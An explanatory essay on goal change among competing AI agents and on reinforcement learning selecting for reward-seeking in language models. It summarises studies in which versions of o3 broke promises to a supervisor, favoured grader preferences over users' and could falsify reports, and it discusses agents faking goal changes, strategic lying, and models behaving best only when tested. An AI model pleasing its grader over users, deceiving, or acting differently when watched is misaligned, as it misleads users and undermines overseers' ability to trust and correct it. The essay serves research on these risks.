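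Suppose a machine that cares only about making paperclips tries to buy steel on credit. The steel would yield 1,000 paperclips, and paying for it would cost the machine the equivalent of 400. Both sides would gain from the deal. But once the machine has the steel, it would net 600 paperclips by paying and 1,000 by refusing to pay. A supplier who can see that the machine cares only about paperclips will predict that it won't pay and refuse to deliver, so the machine gets nothing.

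Now suppose the supplier can see the machine rewrite its goal so that breaking a promise counts as a loss of 500 paperclips. Paying is now worth 600 paperclips to the machine and cheating only 500, so the supplier delivers. The machine has gained 600 paperclips by its old goal's measure because it is no longer a pure paperclip maximiser.

An agent has reason to change its goal only if it expects the change to advance its present goal, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly see its goal. Miller and colleagues consider three kinds of environment. An agent far more powerful than everyone else has no reason to change. An agent with a few powerful neighbours will probably make some changes. In the third kind, many agents with the same technology compete for scarce resources without coordinating, and falling slightly behind is fatal. Every agent then gains by giving a little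 more weight to influencing others and a little less to what it originally wanted. As the others do the same, the weight on the original goals falls towards zero, and the survivors may all end up with much the same goal.

In the paper's opening story, a paperclip machine of roughly human ability changes its goal to give its programmers' wishes half the weight, so that they won't switch it off. When it later becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, its new goal no longer favors doing so.

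The process can also reverse the original goal. In another example, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that values both products equally. They then meet a powerful agent that values thumbtacks, places negative value on paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt the same values. Giving in produces enough extra thumbtacks to be worthwhile under their mixed goal. The original paperclip maximiser now places negative value on paperclips, although each change seemed sensible under the goal it had at the time. It could have avoided this by binding itself at the start to refuse any later change that would be a loss under its original goal.

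### Does single-mindedness cost trust?

The steel example suggests that a visibly single-minded agent will lose partners only when it would gain by betraying them and they have no other protection. The supplier could demand payment in advance, or a court could make cheating unprofitable. People trade every day with firms that they know want their money, without needing those firms to care about them. A single-minded agent is even attractive as a partner in one way, because others can easily predict what it will do and what it will accept as payment.

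Reputation can also lead an agent to keep a promise it would rather break, if it expects many future deals. Miller and colleagues give two reasons why this may not be enough. First, a single betrayal may be worth more than all the later deals. Second, an agent that can rewrite its goals has less to lose by ruining its reputation, because it can cheat first and then make itself honest to win new partners. Once others know that an agent could make itself honest, its failure to do so also looks suspicious.

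Complete honesty can also put an agent at a disadvantage. Suppose an agent must defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid only the fields if they can't tell. An agent that cannot lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever that is true, so attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak, and it loses the castle half the time. Attackers can't trust what a known liar says, so they raid its fields every time. The liar does better if losing the castle is more than twice as bad as a raid. The best goal to show to others may therefore fall short of perfect honesty.

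Partners worry about a narrow goal because it gives no weight to their interests. But once an agent has adopted a goal that does, they want that goal to stay fixed. They would be foolish to rely on a machine that had hidden a program to restore its old goal later, and Miller and colleagues expect agents to spend resources guarding against such programs left by their earlier selves. A permanent, narrow goal of keeping every promise might attract more partners than a broad goal that changed every year.

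Miller and colleagues offer arguments and illustrations but did not run a simulation or an experiment. They assume that an agent can edit its goal cleanly and let others check the result. Nobody can yet read a modern neural network's goals that reliably, and an agent would gain even more by only pretending to change. Their argument also does not support the idea that competition produces broad goals. In the harshest environment, the agents replace many different narrow goals with a shared one, to influence others well enough to survive.

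### Training as selection

During reinforcement learning, a single model's possible behaviours compete. A behaviour can spread even if it doesn't affect the reward, as long as it tends to occur with behaviours that do earn reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a small artificial policy trained by GRPO, which compares each answer with others in its group. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but a separate trait became more common when good actions tended to have it and less common when poor actions did. The trait could not spread if no action displayed it at the start.

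*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts some of these changes in real language models using an equation that combines how common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning and how much better it scored than the alternatives. A similar equation for reward, fitted to a single training run, predicted the reward gains in 318 runs fairly well (r = 0.79).

One of the traits that spread could be *reward-seeking*, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The *grader* is the automated process that scores the model's answers. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. The boat that circled for points was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a grader. A model might also refrain from cheating on a coding test only because it expects the grader to catch it, which is reward-seeking without reward hacking.

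### Teaching a model what its grader likes

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model whose goal is to please its grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to do the task whenever the grader rewards good work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed. They used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one long reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

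They wrote thousands of false documents, such as news articles and company style guides, about a trivial choice in computer code. In one set, the grader preferred single quotation marks while users preferred double ones. In the other, the preferences were reversed. They trained one copy of the model on each set, gave both copies the same programming tasks, and calculated

grader gap = rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

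If the first copy uses single quotes 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap. The documents had to give the grader and users opposing preferences because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users shared it, and change its style to please them.

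Højmark and colleagues repeated this with two other features of code and other pairs of authorities, including OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. That took 36 retrained models for each of the four versions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew as the original training went on. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so later versions had not simply become more obedient in general.

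They then ran a higher-stakes test in which a model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool it needed to finish its task. This time the documents put finishing the task in conflict with honesty.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
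| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's 87 per cent was close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents. A second test, in which the model could falsify official reports, showed a similar pattern. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, gives an example in which a user asked a late version for a random odd number. A stray note showed that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

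The method passed two checks. When the researchers trained models to please a particular authority, it mostly identified the right one. And after another group trained an open OpenAI model to reward hack, the gap on one coding feature rose from 33 to 86 points.

However, the main result comes from one training run at one company, on versions of a model that had not yet received safety training. On two of the four main sets of coding tasks, the rise was smaller and the evidence was mixed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in a relevant way, or the effect may be less general than it looked.

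The study also can't show whether pleasing the grader had become a final goal. A model might do it only to stop its developers from changing something else it cared about. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason why training could favour the simpler goal of seeking reward for its own sake. A model that seeks reward for some further purpose needs extra reasoning to connect the two, and that reasoning may disappear if it never changes what the model does in training.

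### Why variety might favour a narrow goal

The same essay suggests that training might favour a single goal that applies everywhere, because the model practises it in more situations than any specialised habit. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tries to express such reasoning mathematically. It introduces a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on language models. One prediction is that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

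A made-up calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose training has 1,000 steps, and each step multiplies a strategy's weight by 1.02 if the strategy scores well on that step's task. Each kind of task has its own trick, which starts with a weight of 0.1. The strategy of working out what the grader rewards succeeds on every task but starts with a weight of one in a million.

With two kinds of task, each trick gets 500 steps of practice and ends with a weight of about 2,000. Reward-seeking gets all 1,000 steps but reaches only about 400, so each trick still outweighs it. With ten kinds of task, each trick gets only 100 steps and ends at about 0.7, while reward-seeking again reaches about 400, more than 500 times as much.

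An earlier mathematical model in *Physics of RL* shows the same pattern. Reward-seeking takes over if there is enough variety, and the rarer it is at the start, the more variety it needs. A comment under *Physics of RL* points out the main condition that reward-seeking must carry over between tasks more easily than the trained model can learn each task's own skill.

Reward-seeking works on every kind of task, but so does an honest effort to do what the user asked, provided the grader is good. A model that has read a great deal of human writing probably starts out much more inclined towards honest effort. Suppose honest effort starts with 10,000 times the weight of reward-seeking. If the two score equally well, it keeps that lead however varied the tasks are. But if grading mistakes let reward-seeking grow by 2 per cent a step while honest effort grows by 1 per cent, reward-seeking has nearly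 twice the weight of honest effort after 1,000 steps. In this example, varied tasks weed out the specialised tricks, and which general strategy replaces them depends on the quality of the graders.

Training can also spread better habits than the pursuit of a narrow goal. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk, and the improvement extended well beyond those situations.

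If a model does become a reward-seeker, its goal is narrow but requires a wide range of skills, because pleasing graders of code, mathematics and medical advice takes competence in all three. The goal therefore need not hold the model back during training. Its usefulness afterwards is less certain because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, nothing ties a reward-seeker's behaviour to its developers' intentions when no grader is present. Customers might then switch to a more reliable rival, but developers would have trouble removing the model beforehand, since it would behave best whenever it thought they were testing it.
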